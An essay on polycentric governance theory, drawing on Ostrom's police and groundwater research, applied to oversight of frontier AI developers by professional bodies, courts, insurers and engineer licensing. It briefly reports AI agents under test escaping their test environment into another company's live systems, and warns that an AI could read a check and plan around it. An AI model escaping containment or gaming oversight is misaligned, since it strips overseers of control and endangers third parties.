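# Polycentric oversight of frontier AI developers by professional bodies, courts and insurers

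## What polycentric governance is, and who would oversee AI developers

In polycentric governance, many formally independent authorities with overlapping powers act under shared rules, and none is supreme. Scholars of American city government developed the idea in the 1960s. In its opposite, monocentric governance, one authority makes and enforces the rules and has the final say on them. Polycentric governance of artificial intelligence would put the companies that build the most capable systems under several authorities at once, chiefly professional bodies, courts and insurers, rather than under a single public regulator.

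### The developers and the dispute over them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. The United States has few of them. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft also trains its own models but is not among the six signatories.

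The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each aims to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

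People dispute whether that is enough, and the companies' own leaders have made it harder to say yes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow improvements to its most capable models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept that both men mean what they say, but point out that a company can slow only its own work, not its rivals'. They wrote after agents under test at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and reached another company's live systems. They object that independent evaluators can look and warn, but no laboratory, as far as they can see, has yet described anyone outside the company who can stop anything.

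Others in the industry answer that the companies should get the engineering right themselves and let independent evaluators question them, much as auditors examine their accounts. Rosenbacke and colleagues support independent questioning but doubt this arrangement, because an audit takes place after the training run and a company can stop paying its supervisor.

They also argue that nobody controls the whole of frontier AI. They favour oversight by several partly independent bodies that watch each other, each able to do something the others cannot, and they call this polycentric, a term from governance theory. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) applies the same word to oversight spread across model design, technical evaluation, professional norms, legal rules and public accountability. Both uses are looser than the original, since the first leaves out shared rules and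 the second divides responsibility among layers without requiring that any two have power over the same decision.

### When many authorities form a system

The idea of polycentric governance began as a response to mid-twentieth-century reformers who thought American metropolitan areas were poorly governed because they had too many separate counties, cities and special districts. The reformers wanted one dominant centre. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that different public services may need organisations of different sizes, and that the apparent disorder might be a different kind of order. They called it polycentric, meaning "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Elinor Ostrom quoted this definition nearly fifty years later in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009),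 after testing the idea on water agencies and police departments.

Formally independent centres make up a system only if they also take one another into account, by competing, by contracting and cooperating, or by taking their conflicts to some central mechanism. How far they do so is a question of fact that must be settled case by case. Two bodies that inspect the same AI developer but ignore each other's findings do not form a system. Ostrom and colleagues also conceded that competition and collaboration among governments can do damage, and may then require some central decision-making for the whole area.

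They also mentioned water resources and international affairs as uses of the concept beyond cities. But the metropolitan governments existed mainly to supply services to residents, whereas the authorities over AI developers would exist to restrain a handful of rich and technically expert firms. Success in supplying services is weak evidence that polycentric governance would succeed in restraining those firms.

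The term "polycentric" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who used it in essays collected as *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). His model was the scientific community, whose members share the aim of finding truth but choose their own problems, with no director assigning the work.

In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom wrote that the 1961 paper had a serious gap because he and his co-authors had neglected the general rules within which independent centres adjust to one another. He also drew a sharper contrast with monocentric order, in which one office or decision structure determines, enforces and alters legal relationships and holds the ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. In a polycentric system, many officials and bodies each hold a limited and fairly autonomous share of those powers.

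Later work has tried to define the concept more precisely. In *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, McGinnis (2015) reduces its core to multiple centres of authority, overlapping jurisdictions and an overarching system of law or other shared institutions. He counts jurisdictions as overlapping when they have people, resources or institutions in common. He leaves good order out of the core definition because nobody can presume it in advance. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) includes order in the ideal and lists six ways in which real systems fall short of it, including coordination failure. The 2015 definition suits an inquiry into AI oversight better because it separates the claim that an arrangement is polycentric from the claim that it works, which advocates tend to conflate.

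Polycentric governance can look much like decentralisation from outside, but under decentralisation someone at the top can take the power back. A regulator that hires private firms to do its inspections, under contracts it can cancel, has decentralised its work but remains the only centre. Vincent Ostrom's extreme case of a directed order is a superior who commands one subordinate to destroy another. An independent centre can refuse such a command, and for Ostrom independence depends on some power of veto over the other centres. By that standard, an auditor whom a developer hires and can dismiss is not a centre, however good its findings.

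Anarchy lies at the other end. Aligica and Tarko (2012) argue in *Polycentricity* that many centres make a polycentric order only within an accepted set of rules. They count some peaceful forms of anarchy as polycentric, because rules function there without a single enforcer, but exclude violent and chaotic forms. A small-scale example of anarchy would be a licensing board forbidding an engineer to disclose a test result that a court had ordered the engineer to hand over, with no agreement on which order prevailed.

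In a polycentric system no centre is supreme, so the centres enforce the shared rules against one another. Vincent Ostrom's example was the American constitution, which divides power so that each branch can block the others, lets private individuals take officials to court, and cannot be amended by ordinary legislation. He was answering Thomas Hobbes, who held that law needs somebody with ultimate authority to make and enforce it, and that whoever holds this authority stands above the law.

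That answer works for a constitution people already obey, but the shared rules for AI developers would mostly be ordinary contract, injury and professional conduct law, which a legislature can rewrite. Courts, boards and insurers would therefore be independent of one another and of the developers, but less independent of the state. The realistic choice for AI is how polycentric to make oversight. Vincent Ostrom accepted that a mainly polycentric system may have monocentric parts, and that a mainly monocentric system may have polycentric ones.

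### What keeps such an order going

No central authority maintains a polycentric order, so its members have to. Vincent Ostrom gave three conditions under which they will: centres must be free to enter and leave, participants must have their own incentives to enforce the general rules, and there must be an orderly way to revise those rules when they stop producing the results people wanted. Aligica and Tarko point out that revision requires both a procedure for changing the rules and some understanding of what a given rule does in given circumstances.

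Professional bodies, courts and insurers meet the entry condition to different degrees. An insurer can enter the market for AI risks if it has the capital and an insurance licence, and it can leave by declining to renew its policies. Engineers can found an association, though only a legislature can reserve work for the association's members. Private citizens cannot found a public court, but they can set up arbitration. Vincent Ostrom took the spread of private arbitration among traders and professions as a sign that people organise such bodies themselves where the official courts cost more.

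Incentives to enforce look more promising. An injured person sues for money, an insurer wants fewer claims, and a professional body wants to protect its members' reputation. Orderly revision is probably the hardest condition to meet, more because a rule's effects are hard to understand than because the procedure for changing it is difficult. Legislators and judges learn what a rule does by watching it operate, and a developer may replace its model before they have learned how the rule worked on the last one.

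A polycentric order can keep itself going and still perform badly. Vincent Ostrom restated separate requirements for efficient performance from the 1961 paper: authorities whose size matches the reach of the problem, cooperation where it benefits them jointly, and somewhere to take their conflicts. Matching size to reach is awkward for AI because a model can do harm in any country where people use it, while a licensing board's powers usually stop at a border.

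### The levers of professional bodies, courts and insurers

Here, a centre is a body that can make some decisions on its own authority. Professional bodies, courts and insurers are all centres, but they act on different things and at different times.

A professional body oversees individual practitioners and has little power over the companies that employ them. It decides whom to admit, sets standards of conduct, and can reprimand, suspend or expel members who break them. The effect of expulsion depends on professional licensing, a rule that only people admitted by the body, and subject to its discipline, may do certain work. Licensing gives engineers a strong personal reason to refuse an unsafe instruction, because expulsion would take away their right to do the job. Without it, an expelled engineer loses a title but can keep doing the same work.

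A court can award damages to people an AI developer has harmed, and it can order the developer to do something or to stop. But it can act only when someone brings a case, and that person needs standing, the legal right to sue, which usually requires showing that they were harmed themselves.

What a claimant must prove depends on the rule of liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the court compares what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done. Under strict liability, the developer is liable even if it was careful, but the claimant must still show that the developer's system caused the harm.

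Insurers influence developers through contracts. An insurer sets a price for taking on a developer's risk and attaches conditions, such as outside testing before release. It can also add an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from cover, or refuse cover altogether. It can do all of this before any harm occurs and without anyone being accused of wrongdoing. But a developer can decline to buy insurance unless a law, an investor or a customer requires it.

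Insurance creates a risk of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer and by making payment depend on precautions.

A developer is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the threat of those damages then fails to deter it fully. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million. Removing the risk would be worth up to $50 billion to society but, on this calculation, at most $500 million to the developer.

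Professional bodies, courts and insurers also depend on one another. A court may consult a professional code when it decides what reasonable care required. An insurer prices the damages it expects courts to award, and a professional body can open a disciplinary case on facts that came out at a trial. This is the mutual adjustment that Ostrom and colleagues looked for in a system. Through it, weakness in one centre spreads to the others as easily as strength does. Where courts rarely hold developers liable, for example, developers have little reason to buy liability insurance, and insurers have little liability risk to price.

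### Information and the right to act

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control over an AI developer as requiring identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time. For professional bodies, courts and insurers, information and authority come first. An insurer can do little about a danger it learns of at a company it does not insure, and a court with the power to halt a release cannot act on facts that nobody brings before it.

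Supporters of polycentric governance and supporters of a single public regulator disagree about how far either need can be met, and about what follows if both are. They differ on four questions. What can outsiders find out about what happens inside a developer? Who has standing to sue a developer, or the authority to act against it outside court? Can anyone pay for harms that exceed what the developer and its insurers are worth? And do overlapping checks make oversight more reliable, or do they suffer common-cause failure, all failing at once because they relied on the same faulty source, such as the developer's own test results?

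## The case for many overlapping authorities

The best evidence for polycentric governance comes from fieldwork by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues on police departments across the United States and groundwater in southern California. Neither involved anything like an AI developer, so the findings apply to AI oversight only to the extent that the reasons for success carry over. Some of those reasons carry over much better than others.

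### Small police departments and large ones

American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s wanted to cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas sharply, in some proposals by 90 per cent. In *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* (1975), Elinor Ostrom looked for the evidence behind these proposals. A presidential task force had listed departments and their staff numbers, but she pointed out that such lists do not show how well a department performs.

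Her own team had begun to study the question in Indianapolis in 1970, comparing three small cities, Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence, with three adjacent neighbourhoods that the Indianapolis police patrolled. All six areas were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses. The small cities had 18 to 25 officers each, while Indianapolis had more than 1,100 for nearly 500,000 people. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) reports that the large department did no better on any indicator. People in its neighbourhoods suffered more crime, got help less often, waited longer for it and thought less of their police.

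The cost comparison was less clear, because residents of the small cities got more but also paid more. Their cities spent $12.76 per resident, against an estimated $10.72 in the Indianapolis neighbourhoods.

Colleagues repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville and again found that small departments did better. In each matched set of neighbourhoods there, small departments stopped residents at almost the same rate as larger ones, so it is unlikely that they won goodwill by being lenient.

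Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor black villages outside Chicago, relied heavily on part-time police officers, and the presidential task force had singled out such departments as a problem. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per resident on policing three similar neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods were no more likely than the villagers to report good experiences with the police, and somewhat less likely to rate them well.

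A larger study of 44 St. Louis neighbourhoods in 1972 found that middle-sized police departments, with 11 to 76 officers, did better on several measures than both smaller and larger ones. In 79 per cent of the neighbourhoods they served, an above-average share of residents said the police responded very rapidly, compared with 33 per cent for departments with ten officers or fewer and 9 per cent for the largest. However, residents served by the largest departments were the least likely to know somebody the police had mistreated.

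These studies mostly compared small departments with large ones. Whether many authorities in one area do better than a few is a separate question, and the team's evidence on it was less consistent. Whitaker and colleagues looked back at a national survey that the team had re-analysed. The results gave the reformers no support when police jurisdictions were counted per 100,000 inhabitants, but some support when the absolute number was used, particularly for their claim that fewer jurisdictions would mean lower spending.

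### Patrol cars and crime laboratories

*Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) mapped policing in 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states to see how agencies worked side by side. It left out areas that had 1.5 million people or more or crossed a state line, so it doesn't cover the biggest cities.

More than 1,400 agencies in those areas supplied at least one direct service to the public, such as patrol or criminal investigation. Only 83 agencies did crime laboratory analyses, and nearly half of those were state bodies. Small departments relied on others for laboratory work, which left them free to patrol. At ten in the evening, the median department with 5 to 20 officers had a fifth to a quarter of them on the street, compared with about an eighth for the median department with more than 150.

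The team later asked which pattern got more out of the same resources. Parks (1982) set out the method in *Metropolitan Service Delivery Structure and Police Performance*. He counted the agencies supplying each service in an area and compared how much police departments produced from given staff and vehicles. He measured output by crimes cleared by arrest and patrol units ready to respond, and conceded that this ignored fairness and responsiveness to residents. Elinor Ostrom and Parks found that departments were more efficient where many agencies supplied direct services, and also where few supplied indirect services such as radio communications and laboratory analysis.

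The police findings suggest having a few well-equipped testing bodies whose results many authorities use. Testing a frontier model is more like police laboratory work than patrol, because it requires expensive computing, scarce specialists and a degree of access that no developer is likely to give to dozens of separate bodies. Deciding what the results mean in a particular case is closer to patrol. Whether an engineer behaved properly, whether a company took reasonable care and what an insurer should charge all depend on circumstances that staff at a central laboratory would not know.

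The analogy is weak in one respect, because a model tester usually needs the developer's permission, whereas a crime laboratory can examine a sample without the suspect's. With few testers, one bad test could also mislead every authority at once.

The 80-area study also found very little real overlap, which should be awkward for advocates of overlapping checks. Where two agencies covered the same streets, they usually split the work. Some town police patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight and left the rest of the night to the county sheriff. State police took the interstate highways. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help, but Ostrom and colleagues judged true duplication to be negligible. The departments did well by specialising and cooperating, and there is little evidence in the data that checking one another helped.

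Enthusiasm for community policing, the policy many people drew from this research, has also faded with experience. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016), by Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili, reports that it was widely adopted but generally ineffective and often unsustainable, and attributes these failures to strategic interaction among federal, state and local agencies. This doesn't undermine the original neighbourhood comparisons, but it suggests that other levels of government can change what local departments do even when those departments remain formally independent. A licensing board that depended on federal grants or developers' fees would face similar pressure.

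### How the groundwater pumpers reached a settlement

In her 1965 doctoral thesis, Elinor Ostrom studied the West Basin, a groundwater basin on the coast of Los Angeles County. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared it with the nearby Raymond and Central basins.

Rain and runoff refill a groundwater basin slowly. If cities, companies and landowners together pump out more than flows in, the water level falls for all of them, and near the coast seawater seeps in and spoils the supply. Nobody gains much by cutting back alone. California law made the problem worse, because pumpers could strengthen their claim to the water by openly taking it year after year.

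Pasadena, the largest pumper in the inland Raymond Basin, broke the deadlock in 1937 by suing the city of Alhambra and about 30 others. It had standing because it held its own right to the water and could show that other people's pumping threatened that right. Suing so many pumpers at once also brought nearly everyone who mattered into one proceeding.

The court then appointed a state agency, the Division of Water Resources, as referee to establish facts that rivals would accept. Over several years, the agency's engineers studied the geology, worked out how much each party had been taking and estimated the safe yield, meaning the amount that pumpers could take each year without running the basin down. Once the parties had a single set of figures, all but one agreed within months to share the cuts in proportion to their past use. The court imposed the agreement on the holdout, and California's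 Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1949.

The court appointed the same state agency as "watermaster" to check that the parties kept to the bargain. The agency recorded how much each party pumped and reported it to the court and the other parties. A city that cut back could see whether its neighbours had done the same, and could return to court if they had not.

The West Basin was harder, with about 500 pumpers and salt water already moving inland. Three water suppliers sued in 1945, and the next year the pumpers formed a private association where they could negotiate. When the referee concluded that pumping had to fall by about two-thirds, they balked. They eventually settled on a smaller cut and looked for other water to make up the difference. In 1959 voters created a public district that taxes pumping and spends the money on refilling the basins. The county's flood control district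 injects fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out.

The West Basin lawsuit took 16 years to reach a final judgment. The neighbouring Central Basin, whose pumpers had watched this happen, needed about four.

The state did much of the work, which is a fair point in favor of a single regulator. The court could compel the parties, and a public agency supplied the engineers. But neither ran the basins. The pumpers negotiated the cuts, and local voters agreed to the tax. Elinor Ostrom also described a failure in the Mojave Desert, where a similar attempt to settle water rights in court collapsed. The area was much larger and had many small pumpers who opposed limits.

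Pasadena's case is instructive for AI partly because Pasadena had standing to sue before it had good information, and used that standing to get the information. It is hard to name anyone outside an AI developer who could do the same before harm has occurred.

### Eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom compared these basins with fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries while others had failed. In *Governing the Commons* she set out eight design principles that the durable arrangements shared. The table lists these principles alongside the groundwater settlements and the oversight of AI developers in early December 2026. Several of the AI entries draw on Rosenbacke and colleagues.

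| Design principle | Groundwater basins | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The referee mapped the basin, and the lawsuit named the pumpers | The White House accord does not cover Microsoft, and openly released models can run with no company in charge |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Pumpers took cuts in proportion to past use | Each company is to set its own minimum standards |
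| A say in the rules for most of the people they affect | Pumpers negotiated the settlement | Companies write the rules. Microsoft opened its draft code of conduct for models to public comment |
| Monitors who answer to the users | The watermaster reported to the court and to every party | Each company is to hire its own auditor |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Pumpers could complain to the watermaster, then return to court | Outside evaluators can warn or publish but cannot give orders |
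| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | The pumpers' association, with a court behind it | No independent body rules on disputes between developers and evaluators |
| Freedom to organise without outside authorities undoing the result | State law let pumpers settle and create a district | The accord leaves companies to organise their own controls |
| Small organisations nested within larger ones | Pumpers, association, regional district and state | Company, national and international bodies exist, with loose links between them |

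Developers come closest to meeting the principle about freedom to organise, which worries their critics least. The gaps in monitoring and penalties are much more serious.

The principles also need some adapting for AI. Pumpers who drain a basin lose their own water, so they have good reason to police one another, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model puts most of the risk on other people. If the principles were applied literally, developers would monitor themselves, which is roughly what the accord provides. The principles fit AI oversight only if the "users" include the people who would bear the harm, and those people are far harder to assemble than 500 pumpers.

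*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) avoids that difficulty by applying the principles only within a company, as ways to align its human staff and AI agents with its aims. This may help a business that uses AI, but it leaves open who would oversee the developer.

### What overlap should achieve, and on what conditions

The Ostroms claimed that polycentric systems correct their own errors. According to Aligica and Tarko, the Ostroms argued in 1965 that public agencies could behave somewhat like firms in a market, where customers leave a poor supplier. The comparison suits insurers fairly well, because an insurer that underestimates AI risk will lose money, but it suits professional bodies badly, because a board that is lenient with its members may become more popular with them.

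A second argument for overlapping authorities is that they can try different rules and copy whatever works. Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, cautions that nothing in polycentric governance prevents the authorities from all settling on the same approach. If every insurer and licensing board adopted the same checklist for AI models, they could not compare its results with those of other rules.

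Supporters also say that many authorities are harder to capture than one. The research that Carlisle reviews is mixed. Sovacool suggests that special interests will struggle to take over several levels of government at once. Adger and colleagues found that powerful groups can dominate the forums where these levels meet and skew the information that passes between levels. Large AI developers are well placed to do this, since they have more staff, money and technical knowledge than most of the bodies that would oversee them.

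Redundancy is the most intuitive of the claims, and the police research contains an example. Berry Hill was a small independent town surrounded by the territory of the Nashville metropolitan police. Researchers riding in its patrol cars found that its officers routinely went beyond the town boundary. Ostrom reported that the officers sometimes answered calls for the metropolitan force, whose patrols all left the streets for roll call three times a day. Nobody had planned this cover, and an official chart would not have shown it.

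But backup can also make people lazy. Carlisle cites Lieberman's study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar duties. Each could leave the work to the others, and citizens did not know whom to blame. Similarly, an insurer and a professional body might each assume that the other had looked into a developer's safety work.

Carlisle's model, published with Rebecca Gruby in 2019, tries to identify when the benefits will appear. Besides the features that make a system polycentric at all, it lists seven conditions that make good performance more likely:

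- The centres use different rules and methods.
- They exist at different levels and across political boundaries.
- Their combined authority reaches as far as the problem does.
- Generally applicable rules and norms govern what they do.
- They have ways to deliberate and learn together.
- People can hold them to account.
- They have several ways, formal and informal, to resolve conflicts.

Carlisle and Gruby built the model for natural resources and do not claim that it suits anything else. Even for natural resources, it describes an ideal. In a case study of fisheries in the Pacific state of Palau, Carlisle found that a polycentric system fell short of the expected benefits, partly because some of these conditions were missing.

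The condition about reach is the hardest to meet for AI, because models cross the borders that limit most authorities' powers. Accountability is nearly as hard to achieve, and each additional authority makes it harder.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that judges become more likely to err as a dispute affects more people, many of whom never appear in court. Past some point, he thought, judges should leave the matter to markets or politics. The groundwater courts coped because nearly everyone with a large stake in the water was a party to the case. A court deciding whether to halt a widely used AI model would affect millions of people and businesses who were not parties to the case.

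### From water and police to AI

Some scholars who call AI governance polycentric mean only to describe it. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, applies Elinor Ostrom's concept to the field and makes no policy recommendations. The chapter does give examples of authorities taking account of one another, as when American standards officials worked with the OECD on a shared catalogue of AI tools and metrics. It also notes that industry lobbyists promote their preferred rules in several forums across jurisdictions, which is a reason to doubt that having many forums prevents capture.

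Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend polycentric oversight, citing Ostrom and a 2026 article by Kleiner in *Global Policy*, *Governance of AI and by AI*, whose subtitle refers to "reflexive polycentric control". Their centres of oversight are the AI laboratories, other developers, governments and militaries, investors, and the companies that use AI. For example, investors can withhold money, and hospitals can refuse to buy from a developer that will not explain who can stop it. Professional bodies and courts have little part in this scheme, so it only indirectly supports an arrangement built around them.

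Rosenbacke and colleagues also collect fifty older mechanisms for checking power, from football referees to bank supervisors, and observe that almost all began as one small rule. One was the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its own members before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and could expel a bank that failed. This oversight later became statutory. The fifty cases are illustrations, ranked by how well known they are, and cannot show how often such beginnings fail. Three of the authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.

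The older evidence may not transfer fully to AI. The groundwater the Ostroms studied was not visible, despite the common claim that they studied visible resources, and state engineers took years to measure it. But the pumpers had an agreed unit, so once they knew the safe yield, a meter on each pump could show whether somebody was cheating. There is no comparable meter for how dangerous an AI model is. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it, which an aquifer could not do.

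The pumpers also had to go on living beside one another. AI developers look quite promising in this respect, because they are few, watch each other closely and will meet again. But their rivals include companies in other countries that no American court or licensing board can compel to negotiate. A developer may also fear losing its place at the frontier if it shows restraint, whereas a city that pumped less could buy water from elsewhere.

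The comparison is weakest on reversibility. A bad police department can improve, and a depleted basin can often refill, although salt water is hard to remove. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Trial and error among many authorities is a good way to learn if each error stays small and local. When one fishing community adopts a bad rule, its neighbours' fish may survive, but a mistaken decision to release a powerful model could affect everybody, including people whose own authorities had chosen well. The West Basin also took 16 years to reach a judgment, which is long enough for many generations of AI models.

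In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Elinor Ostrom argued that people need not wait for a worldwide treaty before acting on climate change. She was answering the charge that her ideas suited only small and local problems. Households, cities and regions can cut emissions on their own, often with local benefits such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. They learn from one another's efforts, and trust grows as they see others acting. She acknowledged that polluting activity might move to places with weaker rules, that policies might conflict, and that some people would cheat or free-ride.

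The reply is convincing for many of the harms AI can do. A hospital that insists on careful testing protects its own patients even if other hospitals do not, and an insurer can reward one cautious developer without waiting for a treaty. The reply is less convincing for a catastrophe that a single developer could cause. Climate damage builds up from many emissions, so every cut reduces it, whereas one careless AI developer may do all the harm even if nine others are careful.

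Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that contracts and market pressure will constrain only willing developers, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

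## The case for licensing AI engineers as a profession

A licensing statute could cover AI companies, their models or the people who build them. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues for licensing the people. She reasons that engineers make the design decisions that lead to harm, and that outsiders struggle to find a bad decision in a finished model. She also fears that licences for companies or models would tie engineers to the biggest firms, whereas an engineer with a personal licence could leave and start a rival.

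### Who would need a licence, and who could take it away

Sharma would require engineers who build commercial AI products to hold a licence. Academic researchers and contributors to open-source projects would not need one, just as a physician doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. Training a model would count as AI engineering, but a licensing board would have to settle less clear cases, such as compiling the training data or testing the model.

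That decision matters a great deal for frontier developers. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 happened during a test, and a board that exempted research and testing might have had no authority over the people who ran the test.

American states license most professions, but Sharma wants a federal board because AI products cross state lines. Engineers and members of the public would sit on the board, and people who do not practise AI engineering could hold half the seats. Applicants would need formal training, including courses on safety, security and ethics, and would have to show they were competent.

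The board and the professional associations would write a code of ethics and detailed technical guidelines. Sharma would model these on the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry. Thousands of experts spent six years on the manual, reviewing research, testing draft standards in the field and inviting public criticism. She finds existing AI standards sparse by comparison, though a six-year process would be far too slow for AI.

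Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and send serious cases to a formal hearing, with a right of appeal. Penalties could range from censure, fines and compulsory training to suspension or loss of the licence. Complainants would not need legal standing, so the board could take up harms too thinly spread for a court to hear.

### What a licence changes inside a company

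Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety test to release a model on time. Today the engineer can object, but the manager can give the work to someone else. If skipping the test breached a professional code, the risk of losing a licence would give the engineer a reason to refuse and a justification to give the manager. Sharma gives the example of a hospital, which cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if care would fall below the professional standard.

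Much of the scheme's force comes from applying the same licence requirement and penalty to any engineer a manager might ask next. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses, but it may have to delay a release if every qualified replacement has the same reason to refuse.

Still, a company needs only one engineer who is willing to do the work, and a licence protects an engineer's right to practise but not their job. A doctor who loses a post can usually look for work at another hospital. Engineers who train frontier models have only a handful of possible employers, so a portable licence is less useful to them than to engineers in the rest of the industry.

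Sharma also expects engineers to cite their professional duties when they want to share safety information outside the company. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain, and aviation's professional associations encourage airlines and manufacturers to share reports of safety incidents. A similar duty in AI would also help courts and insurers learn of dangers that a developer would rather not disclose.

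### Who decides what careful practice is

A professional standard would also change how courts judge an engineer's work. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, explains the difference in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (2021). In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what reasonable care required and can find a whole industry's usual practices inadequate. A home inspector who followed the standard checklist can still lose if the jury thinks the checklist was deficient. In a malpractice case against a doctor, the jury may ask only whether the doctor followed practices that other doctors accept, which lawyers call customary care.

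Sharma wants courts to apply customary care to licensed AI engineers and to let injured third parties sue them. According to Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, the law does not generally make software developers compensate others for purely economic losses from bad code. The right to sue would fill that gap. Courts have sometimes let third parties recover such losses from accountants. Claimants would also find it easier to show where development went wrong if the profession's code required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors keep notes. In return, juries could not second-guess engineers' work that met the profession's standards.

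American courts would have to change their approach to do this. When Choi wrote, every court to consider the question had refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the judge listed what developers lacked, including compulsory licences, long formal training and a disciplinary system. Choi traces such lists to early twentieth-century sociologists who wanted to separate "gentlemanly" occupations from common ones.

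He would ask instead whether an occupation meets three conditions:

- Bad outcomes are inevitable even when practitioners are competent.
- Those outcomes stem from uncertainty in the science, so experts can reasonably disagree about what to do.
- Society cannot do without the service.

Choi argues that software developers already meet this test without a licence. Sharma believes that courts will refuse to apply the customary care standard to any occupation that lacks compulsory licensing. Choi thinks courts should apply it first, and that a serious code of ethics would follow. The 1992 judgment suggests that Sharma's prediction of what judges will do is more accurate.

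Choi is less sure about AI engineers. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he points out that a conventional programmer writes the instructions that control a program, whereas an AI engineer chooses a model structure, a learning algorithm and some settings, gathers data, and lets training produce the model. That leaves fewer decisions to individual judgement, and the results are easier to measure, so experts may eventually agree on standards that a jury could apply as ordinary reasonable care. However, he finds that many of the initial choices still rest on trial and error and that even competent work will cause harm.

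His main doubt in 2024 was whether society needed AI enough to justify a malpractice standard. He compared AI to early aviation, which American law once considered dangerous enough to hold operators strictly liable, and he recommended strict liability for AI in the near term. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agrees. Many more people now rely on AI, which weakens that doubt and strengthens the case for a malpractice standard.

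Judging care by custom carries a bigger risk for oversight. If every leading developer rushed its safety tests, a jury could find that negligent under the ordinary rule but might have to accept it under the professional one, because rushing would be the custom. Sharma's compulsory code would help only if the board was willing to use it to forbid a common practice.

Courts would also depend on the profession for evidence. Malpractice claimants usually need an expert witness, and Choi notes that many states refuse to hear a claim unless a member of the profession certifies that it has merit. In a field where a few companies employ most of the experts, claimants might struggle to find anyone willing to certify their claims.

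### An examination that hardly anyone took

Computing already has professional bodies, but none of them decides who may work in the field. The Association for Computing Machinery revised its code of ethics in 1992 and 2018 and calls computing a profession. The IEEE Computer Society also represents people in the field, and ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, has offered a certificate in AI auditing since 2025. As of early December 2026, an engineer expelled from any of these bodies could still train a frontier model.

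American engineers tried to create a licence for software engineering. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs engineering licensing examinations, introduced one in software engineering in 2013. The IEEE Computer Society, the Texas licensing board and two engineering societies had developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings, and 19 registered for the next one, in April 2018. NCEES dropped the examination after the April 2019 sitting.

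According to IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of one of those societies, part of the problem was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination. Many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it, and those who were prepared for it could take the computer engineering examination instead.

This record is weak evidence of how a compulsory licence would work, because most software engineers could do their jobs without the qualification and so had little reason to spend time and money on it. But it does suggest that AI engineers will not form a licensed profession voluntarily, and that entry requirements borrowed from older kinds of engineering may keep out capable people.

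### What licensing did for medicine

Sharma's best historical case is medicine. In the mid-nineteenth century, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons reused dropped instruments without sterilising them. After a wave of malpractice suits, doctors campaigned for compulsory licences, medical schools lengthened their courses, and professional associations standardised treatment. Patients got much better care. However, bacteriology and full-time medical teaching arrived in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from licensing.

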